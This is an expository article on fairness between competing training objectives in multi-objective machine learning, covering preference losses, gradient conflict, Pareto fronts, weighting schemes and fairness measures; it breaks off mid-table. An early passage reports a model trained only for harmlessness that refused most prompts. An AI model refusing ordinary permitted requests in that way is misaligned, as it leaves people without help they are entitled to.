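# Procedural fairness between competing objectives in multi-objective machine learning

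## Training one model on several objectives

Multi-objective machine learning trains a single model to meet several measurable goals at once. For example, a developer who wants a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless collects human judgements about each quality, turns each set of judgements into an objective (a number that training should raise or lower), and adjusts one network to satisfy all three. The objectives share one set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour, so any update that makes answers more helpful also changes how honest and harmless they are.

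The trio of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which warned that the best behaviour would involve a compromise between them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gathered separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. They picked the better reply in the helpfulness task, but in the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the worse one. Scoring models that learned mainly from one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, so it got the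 highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score.

Something has to settle the compromise. When the training procedure itself systematically favours some objectives over others, some researchers call that procedural unfairness.

### From human judgements to a loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at something, and training lowers it. No formula exists for honesty, so developers start from preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a reply $y^+$ an annotator preferred, and a reply $y^-$ the annotator rejected.

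The usual bridge from pairs to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that every reply has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one reply depends only on the gap between the two rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$P(\text{annotator prefers the first reply}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

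Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this formula to work in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r$, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ averaged over the pairs. They then train the language model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, to write replies that score well without straying far from a frozen starting copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

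$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from the original, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the second step has an exact solution on paper, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary. The ideal model gives each reply the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

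$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the loss for Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

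The expression inside $\sigma$ measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one since training began. At the first step the model has not shifted, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every objective. Each pair changes the parameters less as the model becomes more confident in ordering it correctly.

With one preference dataset per objective, the same formula gives one loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ per objective. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) sets the problem up this way. In RLHF, each objective has its own reward model, and the developer has to combine scores instead of losses.

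### When gradients conflict

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i$ is the vector of rates at which the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ changes with each parameter. Training repeats the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, d$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step's size and $d$ sets its direction. With one loss, $d$ is the gradient, but with several, $d$ has to combine their gradients, and how they are combined affects the result.

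Suppose a toy network with two parameters has a helpfulness gradient of $(4, 1)$ and a harmlessness gradient of $(-1, 1)$. Their inner product is $4 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -3$. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls gradients conflicting when their inner product is negative, as it is here. Adding the two gradients gives $d = (3, 2)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, a gradient descent step using $d$ lowers the helpfulness loss by roughly 0.14 and raises the harmlessness loss by roughly 0.01. The step favors helpfulness because its gradient is longer, not because anyone decided that helpfulness mattered more.

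The step $d = (0, 1)$ would have lowered both losses by 0.01. Such a step follows a common descent direction, which algorithms such as MGDA (the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm) are designed to find.

Yu and colleagues point out that conflict between gradients does no harm by itself, since adding the gradients is the right way to lower the sum of the losses. They argue that harm arises when three conditions occur together: the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss surface curves sharply. On a sharply curved surface, gradients poorly predict how the losses will change even over a short step, so the update improves the dominant objective less than predicted and worsens the other more.

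In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for performance lost by sharing parameters between goals. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, or both. Of the test items that at least one single-goal model scored correctly, the mixed model also scored 57% correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a strict measure, because the mixed model has to match whichever single-goal model was right. On four adversarial tests that penalise replies which only look helpful, the harmlessness-only models scored 64–74%, while the mixed models scored 21–43%, almost the same as the helpfulness-only models' 21–41%. Model size probably matters, because Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models improved on both kinds of data at once and depended much less on the proportions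 of the mix.

### Dominated models and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of results that Pareto optimal models achieve. The losses below are invented, and lower is better.

| Model | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss | Status |
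|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | Pareto optimal |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pareto optimal |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | Pareto optimal |
| D | 0.70 | 0.65 | B dominates it |
| E | 0.15 | 0.95 | A dominates it |

Pareto optimality only rules out models that could do better on one objective without doing worse on any other. Model A, which helps with nearly any request, including harmful ones, is Pareto optimal, just as B is.

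A training run cannot compare its model with every possible rival, because it has only the gradients at the current parameters. The matching local condition is Pareto stationarity. As Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, define it, a model is Pareto stationary if there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, adding up to one, for which

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i = 0$$

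A model is Pareto stationary when some weighted average of the losses' gradients is zero, which means no direction lowers every loss to first order. Every Pareto optimal model is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary model need not be Pareto optimal unless the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), and those of neural networks generally are not. If one loss's gradient is zero, putting all the weight on it makes the average zero, so a model that is fully optimized for one objective counts as Pareto stationary even if it has barely improved on another.

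### Weighted sums and what they miss

The standard way to train on several losses is fixed scalarisation. The developer picks coefficients $c_i \ge 0$ that add up to one, keeps them constant, and minimises

$$\sum_i c_i \mathcal{L}_i$$

This is simple and takes little compute, but it has a geometric blind spot. When models are plotted by their scores on two objectives, no weighting selects a model that falls below the straight line between two others, even if neither of them beats it on both objectives. Model B in the table is not such a case. With weight $c$ on helpfulness and $1-c$ on harmlessness, model A scores $0.9 - 0.8c$, model C scores $0.1 + 0.8c$, and model B scores 0.6 at every weighting. B therefore wins when $c$ is between 0.375 and 0.625, while A wins below that range and C wins above it.

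On a plot of the two losses, models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum slides that line towards the origin until it last touches an achievable result. Where the front bulges away from the origin (a non-convex stretch), the line stops at the ends of the bulge and never reaches the middle. Tchebycheff scalarisation can reach the middle because it minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With equal weights and an ideal of zero loss, A and C score 0.45 and B scores 0.30, so this rule selects B.

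Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, built a test problem of this shape. Both losses are about 0.63 at the balanced midpoint, while at either end one is 0 and the other 0.98, so the ends have the lower average. In a hundred runs, weighted sums found only extreme solutions. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where eleven weight settings did not find the whole front in a discrete environment. Tchebycheff scalarisation found several, but not all, of the missing solutions in that environment.

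This carries over to language models less than the toy cases suggest, because language models choose their replies at random. Suppose the table's losses are average penalties per reply. A model that answers like A half the time and like C the other half would average 0.50 on both objectives and dominate B. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can reach every Pareto optimal policy when policies may randomise, but not always when they must be deterministic. They add that even with randomisation, the weights can give poor control over which policy training produces. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Panacea* that weighted sums recover the whole front for language models, provided that the model can represent every distribution over replies and that training finds the optimum for every weighting. They call these assumptions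 easy to satisfy, but that seems optimistic for a finite network and a short fine-tuning run.

When a model has too little capacity, weighting the objectives can again miss some good trade-offs. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed linear networks that share one hidden layer among $k$ tasks. If the layer has at least $k$ units, all the tasks can reach their best loss together and the weights hardly matter. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for it, and there can be balanced Pareto optimal solutions that no weighting reaches. This matters little if the objectives barely trade off. For example, *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software around an AI agent, describes a benchmark on which a single candidate ended up best on both objectives.

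For language models, then, the stronger objection to fixed weights is probably their effect during training rather than geometry. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts well and briefly. In 60% of their 92,858 examples the better summary was also the longer one, so the two DPO losses required opposite changes to the model. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, methods that minimise a weighted loss generally improved the heavier objective and worsened the lighter one. Their own method, which adjusts the combined gradient to limit conflict, improved both, so better updates were available than the ones the weighted loss produced.

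### Who chooses the weights

Optimisation theory assigns this choice to a decision-maker, who states how much each objective matters. *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by whether the decision-maker does so before, during or after the search. It notes that stating preferences beforehand assumes the decision-maker knows the problem well enough to state them accurately.

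Language-model training often has no one who decides how to weigh the objectives, and equal weights are a convenient default. If annotators give one overall verdict on each pair, each of them weighs helpfulness against harmlessness in their own way without saying how, as Zhong and colleagues observe. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret both terms as they saw fit. The update rule then adds another weighting, as it did in the toy network, where equal coefficients still produced a step that favoured the longer gradient. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe the whole process as an implicit decision about how to divide a model's limited capacity between competing values.

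The coefficients and the update rule therefore determine whose goals the model serves, often without anyone choosing that result. When is this unfair, and what would a fairer procedure have to do?

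## What procedural fairness means

Philosophers and psychologists distinguish fair procedures from fair results. The usual starting point is *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which John Rawls described three kinds of procedural justice. They differ in whether there is an independent standard for the right result, and in whether the procedure is certain to meet it.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is certain to meet it. Rawls's example is a cake that several people want to share equally. If the person who cuts it takes the last slice, they have good reason to cut equal slices. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure that is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. When people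 freely place fair bets, any final distribution of their money is fair because the bets were fair. Rawls added that the bets must actually take place, so a distribution isn't fair just because fair betting could have produced it.

Which kind applies to training on several objectives depends on whether anyone has a standard for the right trade-off. Suppose a developer has decided that a model must refuse 99% of dangerous requests. Training is then like a trial, in that it aims at a known result but can miss it, and the developer can judge it mostly by the final scores. Often there is no such standard. Pareto optimality does not supply one, because three of the five models in the earlier table (A, B and C) are Pareto optimal. Without a standard, the fairness of a trade-off has to come from the procedure that produced it.

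People also seem to care about procedures for their own sake. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied this in the 1970s. Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, summarise their finding as people accepting an unfavourable outcome if they think the process was fair. People can also be unhappy with a favourable outcome if they think the process was unfair. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, retell a case from the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in which a woman left traffic court angry although the judge had dismissed her ticket. She had brought evidence she found compelling, and the judge never heard it. Many other people reported the same feeling after getting the best result the court could give. A hearing could not have improved their results, so they must have wanted it for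 some other reason.

This evidence is about people with a stake in a decision. It applies fairly directly to the annotators and users whose preferences go into training, but not to loss functions, which cannot feel unfairly treated.

### Three uses in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "procedural fairness" for at least three different demands.

| Demand | Who or what gets even treatment | What has to be even |
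|---|---|---|
| Even reasoning | People about whom a model makes decisions | The weight the model gives to each fact about them |
| Equal say | Agents who all live with the same choices | Influence over those choices |
| Even training | Objectives, or groups of annotators | Influence over the model during training |

Only one of the three, even training, is about competing objectives. The other two are worth understanding first because researchers have formulas for them but not yet for even training.

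### Even reasoning across groups

Suppose a bank's model approves two loan applicants who differ only in sex. The results are equal, but the model may have reached them in different ways. Feature attribution methods are meant to show such differences by scoring how far each input pushed the prediction up or down. The best-known method, SHAP, scores an input by its average effect on the prediction when added to different combinations of the other inputs.

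Explanation Difference (EDiff), the measure that Germino and colleagues propose, compares each person with an imaginary twin who differs only in a protected attribute $A$, such as sex:

$$\text{EDiff} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \phi(x_i \mid A=0) - \phi(x_i \mid A=1) \big\|_1$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. A value of zero means that switching the attribute changes none of the scores. In an invented example, a man gets 0.4 for his income, 0.1 for his education and −0.1 for his debt, while his female twin gets 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2, and sex itself scores zero for both. Both totals are 0.4, so the model makes the same prediction for both, but their scores differ by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. Germino and colleagues worry that such a model would give women reason to pursue education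 even at the expense of income.

They trained small neural networks on nine public datasets to lower the sum of three losses: one for prediction errors, one for the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, and EDiff. They compared these networks with five existing fairness methods across the range of possible weightings of the three goals. Their method came first for 59% of the weightings, and the runner-up for 17%. The comparison favours their method because none of the existing methods trains on EDiff.

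Two methods designed to equalise outcomes ranked worse on EDiff than an ordinary network with no fairness goal. In one run on law-school data, one of these methods, adversarial debiasing, predicted that men and women would pass the bar exam at rates only 0.0003 apart, partly by lowering men's scores because they were men. Its EDiff was 0.43, against 0.03 for the network trained on all three losses.

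Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, compare real people instead of imaginary twins. They pick 50 people from each of two groups and match each with the most similar person in the other group, which gives 100 pairs. Their measure then compares the two sets of attribution scores:

$$\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}} = d_\Phi(E_1, E_2), \qquad E_j = \{\, g(f,x) : x \in X'_j \,\}$$

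$X'_j$ is the matched sample from group $j$, and $g(f,x)$ is the list of scores that explains model $f$'s prediction for person $x$. The distance $d_\Phi$ is a p-value. Wang and colleagues measure the gap between the two groups' sets of explanations, then shuffle the sets together and split them at random many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a gap at least as large as the original. A value near 1 means that the test found no sign of different reasoning, and Wang and colleagues call a model unfair if the value is 0.05 or below.

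To test the measure, the researchers built one fair and one unfair model for each of nine datasets. The fair models used only inputs that correlate weakly with the protected attribute. Eight of the fair models scored at least 0.94, and every unfair model scored 0.012 or less. The ninth fair model, for German credit data, scored 0.53 because its test set of 200 people contained too few close matches. The score is a p-value, which is an awkward measure of unfairness because it depends on the sample size. With few pairs, the test could miss unfairness they had deliberately built in.

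In an older definition from 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues described a classifier's process fairness as the share of users who consider every input it uses fair to use. Wang and colleagues object that this definition ignores what the model does with the inputs, and that surveys are expensive to repeat for every new task.

Both formulas are reliable only if the attribution scores are. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no method can certify fair reasoning just by feeding a model inputs and observing its outputs, because someone could build a model that behaves fairly on the inputs an auditor is likely to try and unfairly on the rest. This is a serious problem for outside auditors but probably a smaller one for developers who measure their own models. Popoola and Sheppard also question the imaginary twins, because if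 being a woman has affected an applicant's occupation, switching the recorded sex but not the occupation does not show how the model would treat a comparable man.

EDiff also handles only one binary attribute at a time. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes a measure for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex. The measure compares how stable each subgroup's explanations are when the inputs change slightly.

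These measures describe how a finished model treats people. They don't measure how training treated the objectives, so a model could have an EDiff of zero even if its training neglected accuracy. Germino and colleagues found something close to this when they trained networks on EDiff alone. Those networks had the lowest EDiff of all and were among the worst at prediction. Evenness of reasoning is also an objective that competes with the others.

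### Equal say for agents

Caiata and colleagues study fairness in multi-agent bandits. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses one of $K$ actions and learns from the rewards. In the multi-agent version, each choice gives a separate reward to each of $N$ agents. The decision-maker's policy is a list of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, one for each action.

In their motivating example, two children both like the front seat of the car best, the back right seat second and the back left seat least. If one child always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, the two may be equally satisfied on average. But only one of them ever gets the front seat, and Caiata and colleagues hold that a good second choice does not make up for that.

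Their definition therefore gives each agent control of $1/N$ of the probability, and the agent's whole share has to go to its favourite actions, the ones with the highest average reward for that agent. Let $F_i$ be agent $i$'s set of favourites and $y_{i,k} \ge 0$ the probability that agent $i$ contributes to action $k$. A policy is procedurally fair if there are contributions for which

$$\sum_{k} y_{i,k} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad y_{i,k} = 0 \ \text{ for } k \notin F_i, \qquad p_k = \sum_{i} y_{i,k}$$

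An agent with several equally good favourites can split its share among them, but it cannot give any of that share to a compromise it finds merely acceptable.

Most policies do not satisfy this exactly, so Caiata and colleagues also define a score by a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all linear:

$$\max_{y \ge 0} \ \sum_{i} \sum_{k \in F_i} y_{i,k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k \in F_i} y_{i,k} \le \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \sum_{i:\, k \in F_i} y_{i,k} \le p_k$$

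The score is the largest part of the agents' shares that fits inside the policy. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when the policy is fair.

In an example with three agents and two actions, agents 1 and 2 get a reward of 1 from the first action and nothing from the second, and agent 3 gets the opposite. The policy picks each action half the time. Agent 1 places its full third of the probability on the first action, which leaves room for only $\tfrac16$ from agent 2. Agent 3 places its full third on the second action. The total is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac56$.

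| Probabilities of the two actions | Average rewards of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Equal-say score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 |

The fair policy gives agent 3 half as much reward as the others. The policy with equal rewards is unfair because agents 1 and 2 make up two thirds of the group but get their preferred outcome only half the time.

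A trained classifier can also have a fair procedure and unequal outcomes, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues built a model to be procedurally fair on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The model got a perfect score on their measure of procedural fairness, yet the rates at which it predicted reoffending differed by 18 percentage points between African-American defendants and everyone else. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes how the opposite case arises. When the data already favour one group, training a model to equalise outcomes makes its decision process favour the other group until the two biases cancel.

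### Finding a policy with equal say

An agent's decision share is the probability that the policy picks one of its favourites:

$$\beta_i(P) = \sum_{k \in F_i} p_k$$

Caiata and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the product of the decision shares, $\prod_i \beta_i(P)$, is procedurally fair. Economists call such a product Nash welfare and normally calculate it from the agents' rewards. In the three-agent example, if the policy chooses the first action with probability $p$, the decision shares are $p$, $p$ and $1-p$. Their product, $p^2(1-p)$, is largest at $p = 2/3$, which is the fair policy.

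The proof starts from the fact that moving a little probability from one action to another cannot increase the product at the best policy. Every action with positive probability must therefore have the same marginal value. This value is the sum of $1/\beta_i$ over the agents who favour the action, and it equals $N$. Crediting each agent $i$ who favours action $k$ with $p_k/(N\beta_i)$ then divides all of the policy's probability among the agents, and each agent's credits add up to $1/N$.

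Some fair policies don't maximise the product. Suppose agent 1 likes two actions equally and agent 2 likes only the second. Picking each action half the time is fair, since agent 1 can place its half of the probability on the first action. Always picking the second action is also fair, and it gives both agents a favourite every time. The product is 1/2 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so maximising it selects the policy that is better for agent 2 and no worse for agent 1. Caiata and colleagues prove more generally that when a policy maximises the product, no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to give some members a larger decision share without giving others a smaller one.

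Maximising the product of rewards, known as Nash welfare over rewards, gives no such guarantee. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 from the first action and 0.99 from the second, while agent 2 gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. The product is highest if the policy always picks the second action, so agent 1 never gets its preferred action. Caiata and colleagues use this example to show that maximising Nash welfare over rewards can leave an agent with no say in which action is chosen.

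Their own definition has an awkward result in the same example. Equal say requires picking each action half the time, which raises agent 1's average reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts agent 2's from 1 to 0.5. They answer that such losses are not a defect, because representation is valuable in its own right. That is plausible for the woman in traffic court, but much harder to accept for agents that care only about their rewards.

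### How often equal say conflicts with good outcomes

Caiata and colleagues also prove that equal say is sometimes incompatible with equal rewards, and sometimes with the highest total reward. Suppose that one agent gets 0.5 from the first action and nothing from the second, while two others get nothing from the first and 1 from the second. The three goals then require three different policies:

| Goal | Probabilities of the two actions | Average rewards | Total |
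|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/6, 2/3, 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Equal rewards | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Highest total | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

The proofs only establish that such cases exist. To see how much equal say costs in general, Caiata and colleagues simulated 7,776 problems with two to ten agents and two to ten actions. They computed the best policy for each goal and scored it from 0 to 1 on all of them. The average scores were:

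| What the policy optimises | Equal say | Equality of rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of decision shares | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equality of rewards | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Total reward | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Product of rewards | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In these results, giving agents equal say lowers the total reward by 3%, while policies aimed at good outcomes often give agents unequal say. Most of those policies scored lower on equal say as the agents disagreed more. In a test with the preferences of 50 real people over four options, the policy with the highest total reward scored only 0.38 on equal say, and the equal-say policy achieved 90% of that reward.

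The high equality scores are less impressive than they look, because the score subtracts averaged squared differences from 1, and squared differences between numbers below 1 are small. In the three-agent example, the fair policy gives one agent half as much as the others and still scores 0.93. Policies that ignored equality and maximised the total averaged 0.97. The researchers also invented the sizes of the rewards in both experiments. The 50 participants supplied only rankings, and the researchers assigned 0.9 to a first choice, 0.63 to a second, and so on, so nobody knows how much the participants cared about getting their favourite.

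### Even treatment during training

Researchers have only recently applied the term to objectives. Two papers that use it this way appeared at the workshop *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*, which Tang, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) held in April at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues, who introduce the algorithm MGDA-Decoupled, write that fixed weighted sums can cause procedural unfairness by "systematically under-weighting harder-to-optimise or minority objectives". They also mention that such sums can favour objectives that match what the model was already inclined to do before this training began.

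The other paper, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), is about groups of annotators. It defines procedural fairness as "preserving distinct preference signals during reward modeling" and later adds that "no preference group is systematically disadvantaged by the construction of the learning objective". The failure it describes is pooling, where developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons and a group's influence grows with the number of comparisons it supplies.

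Neither paper offers a formal criterion for distinguishing fair training runs from unfair ones. Calling an objective under-weighted requires knowing what its weight should have been. Vári-Kakas and colleagues treat equal weights as a neutral baseline when no objective has priority, but they also say that fixed sums can be unfair, and an equally weighted sum is a fixed sum. The two positions are compatible if equal weights are neutral with respect to how much each objective matters but not how hard it is to learn, a distinction that a formal criterion would need to include.

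Procedural fairness would also require distinguishing slow improvement from a lack of data. An objective can improve slowly despite having plenty of data, or quickly with little. Collecting more examples may not help the slow objective, and a larger weight cannot add the information missing from a small dataset.

In practice, both papers assess fairness by outcomes. Vári-Kakas and colleagues report how often the trained model's answers beat a reference answer on each objective, and Gopinadh and colleagues report the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. Such gaps are a reason to suspect the procedure, but they do not prove it is at fault. If annotators agree with one another on 95% of comparisons about helpfulness but only 65% about honesty, a model will match the honesty judgements less often even if training treats the two objectives equally. Better evidence would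 come from changing the training procedure while keeping the data and starting model fixed, and seeing whether the gap shrinks over repeated runs. Repeated runs are needed because both papers define the fault as systematic, and the result of a single run could be due to chance.

### Replacing agents with objectives

Equal say already has an exact definition and a score, and part of the definition transfers well if objectives take the place of agents. Multiplying one agent's rewards by ten changes which policy has the highest total reward, but it doesn't change which policies that agent prefers most, so the equal-say policy stays the same. This is useful for objectives because reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural common unit. The definition also guarantees each agent at least $1/N$ of the best average reward it could get, which would protect an objective from complete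 neglect.

The analogy between agents and objectives fails when it comes to favourite actions. A bandit has a short list of actions, and each agent has at least one that it likes best. The equivalent for an objective would be a whole model, the one with the lowest possible loss on that objective. Such a model may not exist, since a DPO loss can keep falling as long as the model grows more confident. Where such models exist, two conflicting objectives will usually have different ones.

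Equal say would then mean choosing at random between specialists, such as models A and C in the earlier table. This mixture has lower average losses than model B, the compromise, but about half of all dangerous requests would go to a model that helps with nearly anything. A compromise such as model B would get an equal-say score of zero because it is not the best model for either objective, even though developers who train one model on several objectives usually want a compromise.

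Groups of annotators fit the definition better because they consist of people, who can have a favourite among a handful of candidate replies. The difficulty is deciding whether to count people or groups. Suppose agents 1 and 2 in the three-agent example are annotators who share one view and agent 3 holds another. Giving each person equal say requires probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, while giving each view equal say requires 1/2 and 1/2, the policy that scored 5/6 when each person counted separately. Caiata and colleagues would call influence in proportion to a group's size fair, while Gopinadh and colleagues regard it as the problem.

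Counting views has its own weakness, since splitting one group into two increases its combined influence. If there were two groups at first, the split raises that group's share from a half to two thirds. The same can happen with objectives. Vári-Kakas and colleagues train on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and observe that honesty and truthfulness sometimes overlap more than they conflict. If all four objectives had equal weight, telling the truth would then get about half of the total. A developer who merged honesty and truthfulness and kept the weights equal would cut that to a third, without changing anyone's opinion of what the model should do.

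It is also unclear what quantity should be divided into shares. Probability is easy to divide, because raising one action's probability by 0.1 lowers the total probability of the others by 0.1. Training has no such quantity. Equal coefficients did not produce equal influence in the toy network of the previous section, and equal gradient lengths would not either. Scaling its two gradients, $(4, 1)$ for helpfulness and $(-1, 1)$ for harmlessness, to length 1 before adding them gives a step of about $(0.26, 0.95)$. With the same learning rate of 0.01, this lowers the helpfulness loss by about 0.020 and the harmlessness loss by about 0.007. Both objectives now improve, but helpfulness still improves nearly three times as fast.

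## How convergence speed leaves hard objectives behind

A gap in speed like the one in the last example is not always harmful, because the slower objective may catch up with enough training. It may also never catch up, either because training ends too soon or because the shared parameters settle at values that suit the faster objective. These cases need different remedies, and we cannot tell them apart from final scores alone.

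### What makes an objective slow

Suppose that an objective's loss is shaped like a bowl, $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 h(\theta - \theta^*)^2$. Here $\theta^*$ is the best value of the parameter, and the curvature $h$ measures how quickly the gradient grows with distance from it. If the objective has weight $c$ in the total loss and a parameter to itself, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta^* = (1 - \eta\, c\, h)(\theta - \theta^*)$$

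Each step therefore removes a fraction $\eta c h$ of the remaining distance. Progress is slow in a shallow bowl because $h$ is small. The speed also depends on the units of the loss and the objective's share of the data. Expressing a loss as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies $h$ by 100 without changing what the model should learn. If a developer pools all the examples and only 1% concern honesty, the average loss gives honesty a weight of 0.01.

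Real networks have no single curvature, but the gradients of different objectives can differ greatly in size. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on several tasks, sampling each task equally often. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times as large as the one for mathematics. In a second experiment with three kinds of maths problem, the squared gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as those for the other two. The square root of 33 is about 5.7, so arithmetic in effect had a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

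The tasks with large gradients did not have the most left to gain, so potential improvement does not justify the imbalance. Programming had some of the smallest gains in reward, and after the halfway point arithmetic gained the least of the three maths tasks. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. Neither the rewards nor the length of the text explained the differences between tasks. The experiments did not equalise the gradients, so it is unclear how much the other tasks lost. They also used separate prompts for each task, whereas helpfulness and honesty usually apply to the same reply.

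How quickly an objective converges also depends on how often the starting model succeeds at it. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If every reply gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. With a pass-or-fail reward and groups of eight, a model that passes half the time produces a group with both passes and failures 99% of the time. A model that passes 1% or 99% of the time produces one only 8% of the time. An objective can therefore stall because the model almost never succeeds at it, even if there is plenty of data.

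Some rewards also depend on very little of the text, such as a format reward that may check only the tags around a request to use a tool. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that spreading such a reward's credit evenly over a reply gives most of it to words that did not affect the reward. Directing each reward's credit to the relevant words gave the best average results on all three tasks and with all six models.

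Finally, speed depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes how, in simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a solution one at a time, starting with the strongest, while spectral descent, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon, learns them all at the same speed. An objective can therefore be hard under one training procedure and not under another. Learning everything at the same speed is not always better, though, because learning simple things first can act as a useful curriculum.

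### Delay

Suppose that helpfulness and honesty each depend on a parameter of their own, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. Both parameters start at a distance of 1 from their best values, both losses have a weight of 1, and the learning rate is 1. Helpfulness reaches its optimum in one step, because $1 - 1 = 0$. Honesty keeps 99% of its remaining distance at every step:

| Steps | Honesty's distance left | Honesty's loss left |
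|---|---|---|
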